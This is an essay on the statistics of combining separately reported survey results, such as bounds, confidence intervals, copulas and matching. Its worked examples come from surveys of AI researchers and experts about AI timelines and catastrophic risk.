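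The range also depends on where the reader sets the threshold for worry.

| Chance given to extremely bad outcomes | Share of all respondents | Possible share who are also net optimists |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 57.8% | 26–58% |
| At least 10% | 37.8% | 6–38% |
| At least 25% | About 10% | 0–10% |

At a threshold of 50%, no calculation is needed. Someone who gives extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance has at most 50% left for good ones and so can't think good outcomes more likely than bad.

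The survey has a matching result for net pessimists, of whom 58.6% gave extremely *good* outcomes at least a 5% chance. Computing the bounds for this pair requires the share of all respondents who were net pessimists and the share who gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance, both of which are available from the released data. Even without those figures, we know that net pessimists can't be more than the 31.7% of respondents who weren't net optimists, and some of that group may have thought good and bad outcomes equally likely. So at most 18.6% of all respondents (0.586 × 0.317) were net pessimists who gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Net optimists who took disaster seriously (33% of respondents) therefore outnumbered net pessimists who took a very good outcome seriously (at most 19%).

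### Narrowing the range with subgroups

Survey organisers often publish results by region, profession or career stage. If they break down both questions by the same groups, a reader can compute the bounds within each group and average them, weighting each group by its share of the sample, w:

Σ w × max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ Σ w × min(p, q)

where p and q are now the shares within each group. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, prove that this range is never wider than the one from the overall totals. It can be much narrower, as three invented surveys with two equally large groups show.

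| Invented survey | Group 1: near, dangerous | Group 2: near, dangerous | Range from overall totals | Range from groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 0–50% | 0–10% |
| D | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 0–50% | 40–50% |
| E | 60%, 20% | 40%, 30% | 0–25% | 0–25% |

In surveys C and D, half of all respondents think AI is near and half think it is dangerous. In survey C, only 10% of group 1 think AI is dangerous, so at most 10% of that group can hold both views. The same limit applies to group 2, because only 10% of its members think AI is near. In survey D, 90% of group 1 hold each view, so at least 80% of them hold both. That is at least 40% of the whole sample, even without counting group 2.

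In survey E the breakdown doesn't narrow the range, even though the groups differ by 20 points on timing and 10 on danger. "Dangerous" is the less common view in both groups, so averaging the smaller share from each group gives an upper limit of 25% again. The upper limit falls only if the less common view is not the same in every group. The lower limit rises only if the two shares add up to more than 100% in some groups and less than 100% in others. Sun and Zhang state that the ranges with and without the breakdown are equal only when the shares are the same in every group, but survey E is a counterexample.

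A reader can use these conditions to judge whether a breakdown is worth looking for. In the net optimist example, a breakdown by region would lower the upper limit of 57.8% only if people who gave disaster at least a 5% chance outnumbered the optimists in at least one region. Regional medians would not help, because the calculation needs the share of people in each region who hold each view.

Smaller groups narrow the range further, and if each group contained one person the range would shrink to the actual overlap. But small groups also have large sampling errors, which make the range look too narrow. In an invented example, half of a group holds each view, and 25 members answer one question while a different 25 answer the other. The true upper limit is 50%. The two observed shares will usually differ by chance, and the estimated upper limit is the smaller of the two, so it averages about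 44%. These errors don't cancel out across groups, because the estimate is too low on average in every group where the two shares are close.

### Adding sampling error to a range

The limits are estimated from a sample, so they need a margin of error like any other survey result. A wide margin at each end could cover the whole range of possible overlaps, but Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that a researcher may only want to cover the true overlap, which takes narrower margins. If the range is wide, the true overlap can be close to only one end of it. When it is close to the upper limit, the interval will miss it only if the estimate of that limit is too low by more than the margin. A 95% interval therefore needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors at each end, rather than the usual two-sided 1.96.

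This stops working when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. With a range of zero width, 1.645 standard errors would give an interval that is too short, and shorter than the usual interval for a quantity that the data identify exactly. Imbens and Manski avoid this by choosing a multiplier c that depends on the width of the range:

Φ(c + W/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

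Here W is the estimated width, s is the larger of the two limits' standard errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When W is zero, c is 1.96. It falls quickly as the range widens, reaching 1.68 when W equals s.

For the net optimists, 2,704 people answered the question, and each of the two shares has a standard error of just under 1 point. The lower limit depends on the sum of the shares, so its standard error is at most the sum of their standard errors, about 1.8 points. The 32-point range is far wider than that, so c is 1.645, and the interval runs from about 23% to 59%. Sampling error adds less than 5 points to the range. If AI Impacts had surveyed every AI researcher and found the same shares, the range would still be 26% to 58%, because its width comes almost entirely from not knowing how the answers combine.

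Sometimes only one end of the range needs a margin. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that 47% of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question gave at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 16.2% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". These shares add up to about 63%, and sampling error could not plausibly bring the sum to 100%, so the lower limit on the overlap is effectively zero and needs no margin. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) uses the same simplification for a lower limit that its model fixes at zero. The upper limit of 16.2% needs a margin of 2.3 points, so the interval is 0% to 18.5%.

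The Imbens–Manski interval, which *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) calls a standard tool, has known weaknesses. In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2007) found that its proof implicitly assumes that researchers can estimate the width of a very narrow range with unusual precision. The assumption matters little for most pairs of views about AI, because their ranges are tens of points wide.

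The maximum and minimum in the formulas cause more trouble in practice. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) warns that the usual assumptions about estimated limits are unlikely to hold when the limits are the largest or smallest of several quantities. When p and q are far apart, as they are for the net optimists, it is clear which is smaller and the simple margin works well. When they are within a few points of each other, or add up to about 100%, the simple margin can mislead. A cautious reader can then compute the interval using each share in turn and report the wider result.

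### Using partly answered questionnaires

In many surveys, some people answered one question but not the other. Tabri shows that their answers can narrow the range, even if nobody answered both questions and we assume nothing about why people skipped one. This also requires knowing the totals for the whole population from another source.

The method resembles the subgroup calculation, with groups defined by which question people answered. Tabri's example is about the effects of a treatment, but the same numbers work for a survey. Suppose that half of a population answers only a question on timing, and 80% of them say "near". The other half answers only a question on danger, and 80% of them say "dangerous". Suppose also that another source shows that only 50% of the whole population holds each view.

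If 50% of the population holds each view, only 20% of the people who skipped the timing question can think AI is near, and only 20% of those who skipped the danger question can think it is dangerous. In each half of the population, 80% hold one view and 20% hold the other, so at most 20% can hold both. The range for the share of the whole population holding both views therefore narrows from 0–50% to 0–20%.

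The gain is less obvious with three views. Tabri imagines families over three generations, with 20% of each generation in the poorest fifth. A quarter of the families have no income on record, a quarter have only the first generation's, a quarter only the second's, and a quarter only the third's. In each of these last three groups, half of the recorded incomes are in the poorest fifth. That accounts for 12.5 of each generation's 20 percentage points, so the other 7.5 are among families where that generation's income is missing.

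A family that was poor in all three generations has at most one income on record, so it must be counted in at least two of these unrecorded portions. The three portions add up to 22.5 percentage points, so at most half that, 11.25% of families, can have been poor in all three generations, compared with the 20% that the totals alone would allow.

In both examples, the people whose answers were recorded differ from the population. If each person answers only one of two questions, and which one is unrelated to their views, the method does not narrow the range. This limits its value for ESPAI, where AI Impacts assigns most questions at random and over 90% of the people who see a question answer it.

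Random assignment can still allow a tighter limit if some people then refuse to respond. In another of Tabri's constructed examples, a survey has 20 yes-or-no questions about economic security, and each household receives a random five. For each question, 84% of all households would say yes. A fifth of the households don't respond, and every household that does respond says no to exactly one of its five questions. Only the households that didn't respond could therefore say yes to all 20, so the upper limit on the share that would do so falls from 84% to 20%.

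The method is hard to apply to AI surveys mainly because it needs totals from an outside source. There is no census of what AI researchers think, so the best available totals usually come from the same respondents whose answers are incomplete. A survey of the public could take its totals from a large, high-quality poll if both asked the same questions at about the same time. Tabri also treats all the shares as exact and leaves sampling error to future research, so the method cannot yet provide a reliable margin of error for a small survey.

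## Choosing an estimate within the range

An official who learns that between 10% and 40% of researchers hold both of two views may still need a single number, for instance to plan a consultation. The totals for each view aren't enough to determine it, so she has to assume how the answers are related. Analysts commonly use one of four methods, each with a different assumption.

Suppose 40% of researchers say that human-level AI is near and 70% say that it is dangerous. The share who say both must then be between 10% and 40%. The midpoint, 25%, implies that researchers who say "near" are less likely than the others to say "dangerous" (62.5% compared with 75%), so it is not a neutral guess.

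### Treating the answers as unrelated

The simplest method is to multiply the two shares, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. This assumes independence, meaning that people who say "near" are as likely to say "dangerous" as everyone else. The method needs no further data, which makes it a useful reference point for the others.

Opinions about AI are often related, though. A researcher who thinks the whole field is overhyped may give both a late date and a low risk, and if many people reason like this, the true overlap is above 28%. Two signs that answers may be related are a subgroup in which both views are unusually common and a question format that links the answers. The format linked them in ESPAI's 2023 wave. Multiplying the two totals predicts that 39.5% of respondents were net optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but the actual figure was 33.1%.

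### Matching two surveys on shared characteristics

Sometimes one survey asks about timing and another asks about danger, but both record the same background characteristics, such as profession. Analysts can then use statistical matching, which combines the surveys through those characteristics. In its simplest form, they multiply the two shares within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its size:

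estimated overlap = Σ w × p × q

where w is a group's share of the population and p and q are the shares within it who hold each view.

Suppose the researchers fall into two equally large groups. In group 1, 60% say "near" and 90% say "dangerous". In group 2, 20% say "near" and 50% say "dangerous". The overall percentages are still 40% and 70%, but the estimate is now 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 10% = 32%. This is higher than 28% because both views are more common in group 1.

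Some analysts instead match individual records. For each person in the timing survey, they find someone in the danger survey with the same characteristics and copy that person's answer into the first person's record. Nobody in the resulting file answered both questions, although it looks like data from people who did. If the analysts choose at random among the people with matching characteristics, they get the same 32% on average.

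Both versions assume conditional independence, meaning that within each group, people who say "near" are as likely to say "dangerous" as people who don't. The two surveys can't test this assumption because, as Group 1 shows, several different populations would produce exactly the same results.

| Invented: 100 people in group 1 | Both | Only "near" | Only "dangerous" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
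| Smallest overlap | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Conditional independence | 54 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Largest overlap | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

In every row, 60 people say "near" and 90 say "dangerous". The first survey measures the 60 and the second measures the 90, so larger samples would only make those two numbers more precise. Across both groups, the overlap could be anywhere from 25% to 40%.

Since a direct test is impossible, the analyst has to judge whether the shared characteristics explain why the two answers are related. Age or region may explain little. How much someone has thought about AI risk probably explains more, because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that respondents who had thought about it more seemed to give higher probabilities of disaster. If a characteristic hardly predicts either answer, the estimate will be almost the same as under full independence. If adding another characteristic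 changes the estimate a lot, the first set left out something important. Data from even a few hundred people who answered both questions would be better evidence than either of these signs.

### Assuming a correlation

An analyst who expects the answers to be related, but has no shared characteristics to work with, can assume a correlation. A copula is a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one without changing either of them. The most common kind, the Gaussian copula, treats each person as having two hidden scores, one for how near AI seems and one for how dangerous it seems. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The 40% of people with the highest scores on the first say "near", and the 70% with the highest scores on the second say "dangerous". The overlap is then

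Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p), Φ⁻¹(q); ρ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a cut-off on the normal curve and Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution, which most statistical software can calculate.

| Assumed correlation (ρ) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated overlap | 10% | 21% | 24% | 28% | 32% | 35% | 40% |

The extreme correlations give the limits of the range, and a correlation of zero gives independence. This makes it easy to use the method to show how much an estimate depends on the assumed association.

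The correlation in the formula, ρ, is between the hidden scores, and the correlation between the yes-or-no answers is smaller. When ρ is 0.5, the answers have a correlation of only about 0.3. With totals of 40% and 70%, the correlation between answers can't exceed 0.53. Someone who takes a yes-or-no correlation of 0.6 from another study and applies it to these totals will get an overlap of 41.5%, which is impossible because only 40% say "near".

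The choice of copula matters most for extreme views. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many people are in both the 5% who expect AI soonest and the 5% who fear it most. With ρ = 0.5, the Gaussian copula gives 1.2%. Another copula assumes that some people have the same rank on both questions and that everyone else's answers are unrelated. With the same overall rank correlation, it gives 2.5%. For the 40% and 70% groups, the two copulas differ by about one point. An analyst can check the choice against actual overlaps at two thresholds, because a copula that fits only one of them has the wrong form.

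### Borrowing an association from another survey

The fourth method takes the association between the answers from an earlier survey that asked the same people both questions and applies it to the new totals. Iterative proportional fitting does this by rescaling the rows of the earlier survey's table to match the new totals, then the columns, and repeating until both match.

Invented survey A, in which 60 of 100 researchers said "by 2045" and 50 said "dangerous", can serve as the old table.

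| Step | Both | Only "near" | Only "dangerous" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rescale to 40 "near" and 60 "later" | 26.7 | 13.3 | 15 | 45 |
| Rescale to 70 "dangerous" and 30 "not dangerous" | 44.8 | 6.9 | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| After many repetitions | 35.6 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 25.6 |

The estimate is about 36%. The rescaling changes every cell but preserves the odds ratio, a measure of association between two yes-or-no answers. In survey A, people who said "by 2045" split 40 to 20 between calling AI dangerous and not, which gives odds of 2. The others split 10 to 30, which gives odds of one third. The odds ratio is 2 ÷ ⅓ = 6 in both survey A and the final table.

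The method therefore assumes that the association is the same in both populations, even though the totals differ. This assumption is doubtful if two plausible source surveys have very different odds ratios. Survey B, for example, had the opposite association, and using it as the source gives an overlap of 15% instead of 36%. If a small source survey includes nobody who holds both views, the estimated overlap will also be zero, because the method only multiplies each cell by a factor.

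For AI researchers, an analyst could reasonably use the released 2023 ESPAI data, adjusted to match the published 2024 totals. This would assume that worry was related to answers on the other questions in the same way in both years, even though the worried group had grown by 2024.

The four results look similar, but most of them could easily have been different.

| Method | Assumption in the example | Estimate | How far it can move |
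|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | No relation | 28% | 10–40%, the full range |
| Statistical matching | No relation within either group | 32% | 25–40%, the range given the groups |
| Gaussian copula | Correlation of 0.5 | 35% | 21% with a correlation of −0.5 |
| Iterative proportional fitting | Same association as survey A | 36% | 15% with survey B's association |

The last three estimates are close because the example assumes a positive association in each, so their agreement is not evidence for the result.

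### Inferring the association from trends

Changes in group results over time also don't establish whether individuals' answers are associated. Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves, for example, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%. Researchers who expect HLMI sooner could still fear it more than their colleagues do.

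Two hypothetical groups of three researchers show why this doesn't follow. All six move their predicted date 13 years earlier and leave their probability of extinction unchanged.

| Invented | Date given in 2022 | Date given in 2023 | Risk in both years, group X | Risk in both years, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 2040 | 2027 | 20% | 1% |
| Second researcher | 2060 | 2047 | 5% | 5% |
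| Third researcher | 2080 | 2067 | 1% | 20% |
| Median | 2060 | 2047 | 5% | 5% |

The researchers who expect AI soonest fear it most in group X and least in group Y. The two groups' medians match in both years, so the trend can't show which group resembles real researchers.

Inferring something about individuals from group results in this way is called the ecological fallacy. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gave the classic demonstration with data from the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy (a correlation of about −0.53), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (about 0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

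ESPAI's regional results are the closest parallel to Robinson's, because respondents who had studied in Asia, as a group, gave earlier dates (by 11 years) and higher risks. A trend across survey years raises the same difficulty as a comparison across states.

Another weakness of the trend is that ESPAI doesn't follow the same people from wave to wave, so it can't show whether anyone who moved to an earlier date also changed their mind about risk. Events between waves may also have pushed answers about dates and risk in different directions. The 2022 wave ran from June to August, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the next followed in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation all came between the two. New capabilities could have increased people's fear while the prospect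 of regulation reduced it.

Fear may also have changed between 2022 and 2023. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and 1,321 did in 2023. The mean answer rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, but the 95% margin of error on that change is nearly 4 points either way. On a different question, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%.

The next pair of waves would support the opposite conclusion. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the HLMI date had moved five years earlier and the median probability of extinction had doubled to 10%. The relation between the two views among individual researchers could have been the same in all three waves. Anyone can measure that relation directly for 2023 using the released answers.

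### Simulating respondents with a model

Market researchers have begun to use language models to simulate survey respondents. A model that could predict a person's answer to one question from their answer to another might supply the missing association. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. They used 20 two-option questions from five waves of a Pew panel fielded between 2017 and 2021. The same people had answered the related questions, so Wu and Xiao could compare the model's combinations of answers with real ones.

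One test concerned how many people had both credit-card debt and a car loan. Wu and Xiao began with the real share of panellists who owned investments outside a retirement account. They asked the model how likely people with and without such investments were to have credit-card debt, and then how likely each resulting group was to have a car loan. Multiplying these probabilities gave the share of the simulated population with each combination of the three. They compared the simulated population with 3,360 real respondents, of whom 52.1% had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan.

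| Share with both credit-card debt and a car loan | |
|---|---|
| Possible range from the real totals | 0–40.6% |
| Real respondents | 28.0% |
| Full independence | 21.1% |
| Conditional independence, given investments | 21.2% |
| Model, predicting each debt from investments alone | 16.9% |
| Model, also using the first debt to predict the second | 16.1% |

The estimates that assumed independence and conditional independence were both about 7 points too low. Matching on investments barely changed the estimate, because people with one kind of debt were more likely to have the other whether or not they owned investments. Conditional independence fails this way in practice, and Wu and Xiao could detect the failure only because they had both answers from the same people.

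The model did worse than either, largely because it got the separate totals wrong. In the version that gave 16.1%, it put credit-card debt at 43.7% and car loans at 30.6%, both well below the real figures. It correctly predicted that people with one kind of debt are more likely to have the other, but with an odds ratio of 1.7 instead of the real 3.3. Applying the model's odds ratio to the real totals, as in iterative proportional fitting, would have given about 24%. That is closer to the truth than the estimate that assumes independence, so the model's association was somewhat useful in this case.

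The associations were much less reliable elsewhere. Among savers and non-savers together, people with a retirement account were less likely to have medical debt (odds ratio 0.48), but the model's estimate showed almost no relation (0.97). The model greatly exaggerated the association between two questions about race relations, with an odds ratio of 0.08 instead of 0.60. It predicted that 16% of men who said traditional values described them well would see men and women as similar in what they are good at in the workplace, but 56% did. Some associations were accurate, such as the one between views of the economic system and of labour unions (2.7 in the model, 2.8 in reality), but nothing in the model's output distinguished the accurate ones from the rest.

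Wu and Xiao also found that the simulated population depended on the order of the questions. For any real population, it makes no difference which answer comes first:

P(credit-card debt) × P(car loan, if credit-card debt) = P(car loan) × P(credit-card debt, if car loan)

Reversing the order of the two debts changed the combination of answers for 8.8% of the simulated population. For the questions on race relations, it did so for 11.9%. The two orders can't both be right, so at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference, which is 4.4% for the debts and about 6% for race relations. This check is a useful first test of simulated respondents because analysts can run it without any real answers. But passing it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. When the model predicted the two race answers separately, the order made no difference by construction, yet 23% of the simulated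 population would have had to change answers to match the real one.

The study covers one version of one model and a small set of questions that Wu and Xiao selected, none of them about AI risk, so it can't show how often such errors occur. But it shows that an analyst who uses simulated combinations of answers needs real ones to check them against.

Language models' answers about AI risk are not additional evidence of what people believe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models ESPAI's general extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median in 2024 and twice the one in 2023. But the models' answers varied far less than people's do. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Almost none of the models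 gave extinction a 25% chance, although about a quarter of researchers did in 2024, so using models as substitutes for researchers would miss nearly all of that group. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so published polls in their training data may explain part of the agreement among models.

### Reporting the estimate

Whoever publishes an estimate should give the range first, then the estimate with its assumption, and then the results under other plausible assumptions. For the 2024 ESPAI results on risk and pace, where 51% of researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance and 34% preferred slower progress, a report on the overlap could read as follows:

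Between 0% and 34% of researchers held both views. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 17%. If they were positively correlated (0.3 to 0.5 in a Gaussian copula), it would be 22% to 25%, and if they were negatively correlated (−0.3), it would be 13%.

The range comes first because it depends only on the survey results, apart from sampling error, so a reader who rejects every later assumption can still use it. Stating the assumption behind the estimate also lets readers replace it when they know more. For example, someone with good reason to think that worried researchers favour slower progress can use the figures above 17% and explain why.

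The alternative assumptions should be ones that a knowledgeable critic might hold. Assuming a correlation of −0.9 between fearing AI and wanting it to slow down, for example, would widen the range of results without making them much more informative. If another survey has measured the association in a similar population, the odds ratio from that survey should be among the alternatives.

Sometimes the range alone is enough to make a decision. Suppose the official in the invented example will hold her consultation if at least 10% of researchers think AI is both near and dangerous. The lower limit of the range is 10%, so she can go ahead without choosing an estimate. If her threshold is 30% instead, the estimates fall on both sides of it, from 28% under full independence to 36% with survey A's association. She would then do better to look for people who answered both questions than to choose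 among the methods.

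## Combining probabilities from different questions

To learn how likely researchers think a disaster is, an official needs their subjective probabilities, not just the share who hold two views. Surveys often spread these probabilities over several questions. One question might be how likely advanced AI is by 2050, and another how likely a catastrophe is if it arrives. A single respondent's overall probability is the product of the two answers. An analyst who has only a summary of each question must multiply means or medians instead, which can give a very different result.

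### Multiplying means and medians

Let X be each respondent's probability of advanced AI, and Y the probability of catastrophe if it arrives. The average overall risk is

mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if people who give a high X also tend to give a high Y, and negative if they tend to give a low Y. Multiplying the two means gives the correct result only when the covariance is zero.

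In an invented survey, half the respondents give advanced AI a 90% chance and half give it 20%. On the second question, half say 40% and half say 2%. The means are 55% and 21%, and their product is 11.6%.

| Invented: who gives which answer | First half | Second half | Average overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High X goes with high Y | 90% × 40% = 36% | 20% × 2% = 0.4% | 18.2% |
| High X goes with low Y | 90% × 2% = 1.8% | 20% × 40% = 8% | 4.9% |

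Every pairing of these answers gives an average between 4.9% and 18.2%. This follows from the rearrangement inequality, which states that the sum of products is largest when both lists are sorted in the same order and smallest when they are sorted in opposite orders. To see why, take two respondents whose first answers are a and b, with a larger than b, and whose second answers are c and d, with c larger than d. Pairing high with high gives ac + bd, and the other pairing gives ad + bc. The first sum is larger by (a − b)(c − d), which is positive. In a longer list, whenever a higher first answer is paired with a lower second answer, swapping the two second answers increases the sum in the same way.

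An analyst who has every answer to both questions, but can't tell which answers came from the same person, can therefore compute the limits on the average risk by sorting the two lists. With only the means, the limits are wider and are again the Fréchet bounds, with means in place of shares. If the means are 55% and 21%, the average risk could be from 0% to 21%.

Medians have no formula like the one for means, as three invented respondents show.

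| Invented | Advanced AI | Catastrophe, if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Second respondent | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third respondent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the medians gives 5%, nearly three times the median respondent's actual overall risk. If the three people exchange their answers to the second question, the median product can be as low as 1% or as high as 9%. Sorting both lists and pairing them in the same or opposite order doesn't reveal these limits, because both pairings give 5% here. In any survey, a person's product can't exceed either of their two answers, so the median product can't exceed the smaller of the two medians. It can be as low as zero.

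The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports two medians from the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. These two medians alone allow the median probability of an event by 2035 to be anything up to 50%. Multiplying them gives 31%, which would be right if ranking the experts by how likely they think the event is produced exactly the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it.

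### Ratios and scenarios in LEAP's ninth wave

The same survey wave asked about a global catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, experts gave a median 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a median 15% chance of one from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by their probability of one from any cause, and the median of these ratios was 67%.

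That equals 10 ÷ 15, but the match was not guaranteed. Each of these invented groups has a median of 10% on one question and 15% on the other.

| Invented | First expert: AI, any cause | Second expert: AI, any cause | Third expert: AI, any cause | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 10%, 40% | 3%, 15% | 12%, 14% | 25% |
| Group Y | 10%, 11% | 14%, 15% | 1%, 20% | 91% |

The typical expert attributes a quarter of catastrophic risk to AI in group X and nine tenths of it in group Y. Only calculating the share for each person shows that LEAP's experts lie between the two. Dividing the median AI risk by the median share is also an unsafe way to estimate the median risk from any cause. In a world of slow progress, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median share was roughly 30%, but the median for any cause need not be about 7%.

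Subtracting 10% from 15% also doesn't give the risk from everything other than AI. For an expert who gave exactly those answers, the risk of a non-AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, because both kinds could occur in the same century. Some panellists doubted that the two kinds can be separated. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that the technology is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Their ratios partly reflect a broad reading of "AI-related", not only a higher estimate of the danger.

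The institute's most quotable finding is that rapid progress raises the risk of an AI catastrophe roughly fivefold compared with slow progress.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.9 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The claim fits the two later dates. By 2030 the ratio is more than twice as large, although the percentage-point difference is the smallest of the three. All three figures are ratios of medians, so they don't show that the typical expert sees a fivefold increase. The institute's estimate that rapid progress would raise cybercrime losses by 52% in 2031 also appears to come from a ratio of medians, since the median forecast of $70 billion is 52% higher than the median of $46 billion.

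None of these figures is an unconditional risk. To get one, an analyst needs each forecaster's probability for every scenario as well as the risk within it:

overall risk = Σ P(scenario) × P(catastrophe, if that scenario)

Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and puts the risk by 2100 at 2%, 4% and 10% in those scenarios. Weighting each risk by the chance of its scenario gives an overall risk of 4.6%. The 2% and 10% are the median risks for slow and rapid progress in LEAP's summary, and the other inputs are invented. The same calculation can't be done for the panel from the summary, because it gives no median risk for moderate progress and the panel's 23% for rapid progress is a forecast of votes, not the chance of that scenario.

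A reader could try to infer the missing weight from the panel's overall medians for AI catastrophe, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If progress can only be slow or rapid, a weight of 24% on "rapid" reproduces the first figure and 25% reproduces the second. This calculation leaves out the moderate scenario and treats medians from a whole panel as one person's answers, so the similarity of these weights to 23% is no evidence that any of the three numbers is the probability of rapid progress.

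### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Readers of a survey that asks about many separate risks may want to know how likely it is that at least one of them comes true. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in which 272 experts, on average, judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the panel's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds from September to November 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every category within their expertise. The published probability for each category is the mean number of points given to the catastrophic level, assuming that governments and companies add no new measures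 against AI risks.

For any set of risks with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

largest p ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

If each of the 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between 10% and 100%. It would be 10% if the catastrophes could only happen together, and 100% if they overlapped as little as possible. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

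Independence is a poor assumption here because many of the risks have common causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the next five years go badly and an 80% chance they go well. Each risk has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe if they go badly and a 2% chance if they go well, so its overall chance is still 10%. If there are 18 risks and they are independent within each case, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%, compared with 85% if they were fully independent.

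Some categories also overlap by definition. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single attack could count as two catastrophes. The result of multiplying the probabilities therefore depends partly on how many categories the researchers used. They didn't ask the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they warn against inferring a high probability.

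Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe should be no lower than roughly that figure. Comparisons between categories are only approximate, because a different group of 34 to 163 experts rated each one. The 18 probabilities add up to over 180%, so their sum sets no useful upper limit.

Both limits hold for means if the same people answer every question, because they hold for each person and averaging preserves them. With medians, only the lower limit is guaranteed to hold. If each of three people gives a 10% chance to a different risk and 0% to the others, the median for every risk is 0%, but the median chance of at least one is 10%.

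Each of the Delphi probabilities already combines several kinds of harm. Catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy, among other outcomes, and MIT FutureTech notes that experts had to use the highest severity level when several kinds of harm were possible. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore come almost entirely from the risk of financial losses. A University of Queensland (2026) press release correctly joined the outcomes with "or" when it described at least a 10% chance of mass deaths, huge losses or global democratic collapse. This figure does not imply that the experts saw a 10% chance of a million deaths.

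A figure can also be too low when it joins two risks with "or". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. The figure apparently comes from the two highest risks, dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. If so, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is between 21.5% and 42.5%, and would be 38% if they were independent. One in five is right only if the two catastrophes almost always happen together. The article also treats gaining the capabilities as the event, whereas the experts were estimating the harm that might follow.

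### Long chains of conditional steps

Each step added to a chain can only lower the chance that all the steps occur, unlike a list of alternative risks, where each addition can only raise the chance that at least one occurs. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a chain to argue that people concerned about AI had greatly overestimated the danger. He wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. His model adapts a 2021 report by Carlsmith, which divides the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps. Bates surveyed 42 people from communities interested in AI risk about AGI that escapes human control. Of these, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

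| Step, assuming AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
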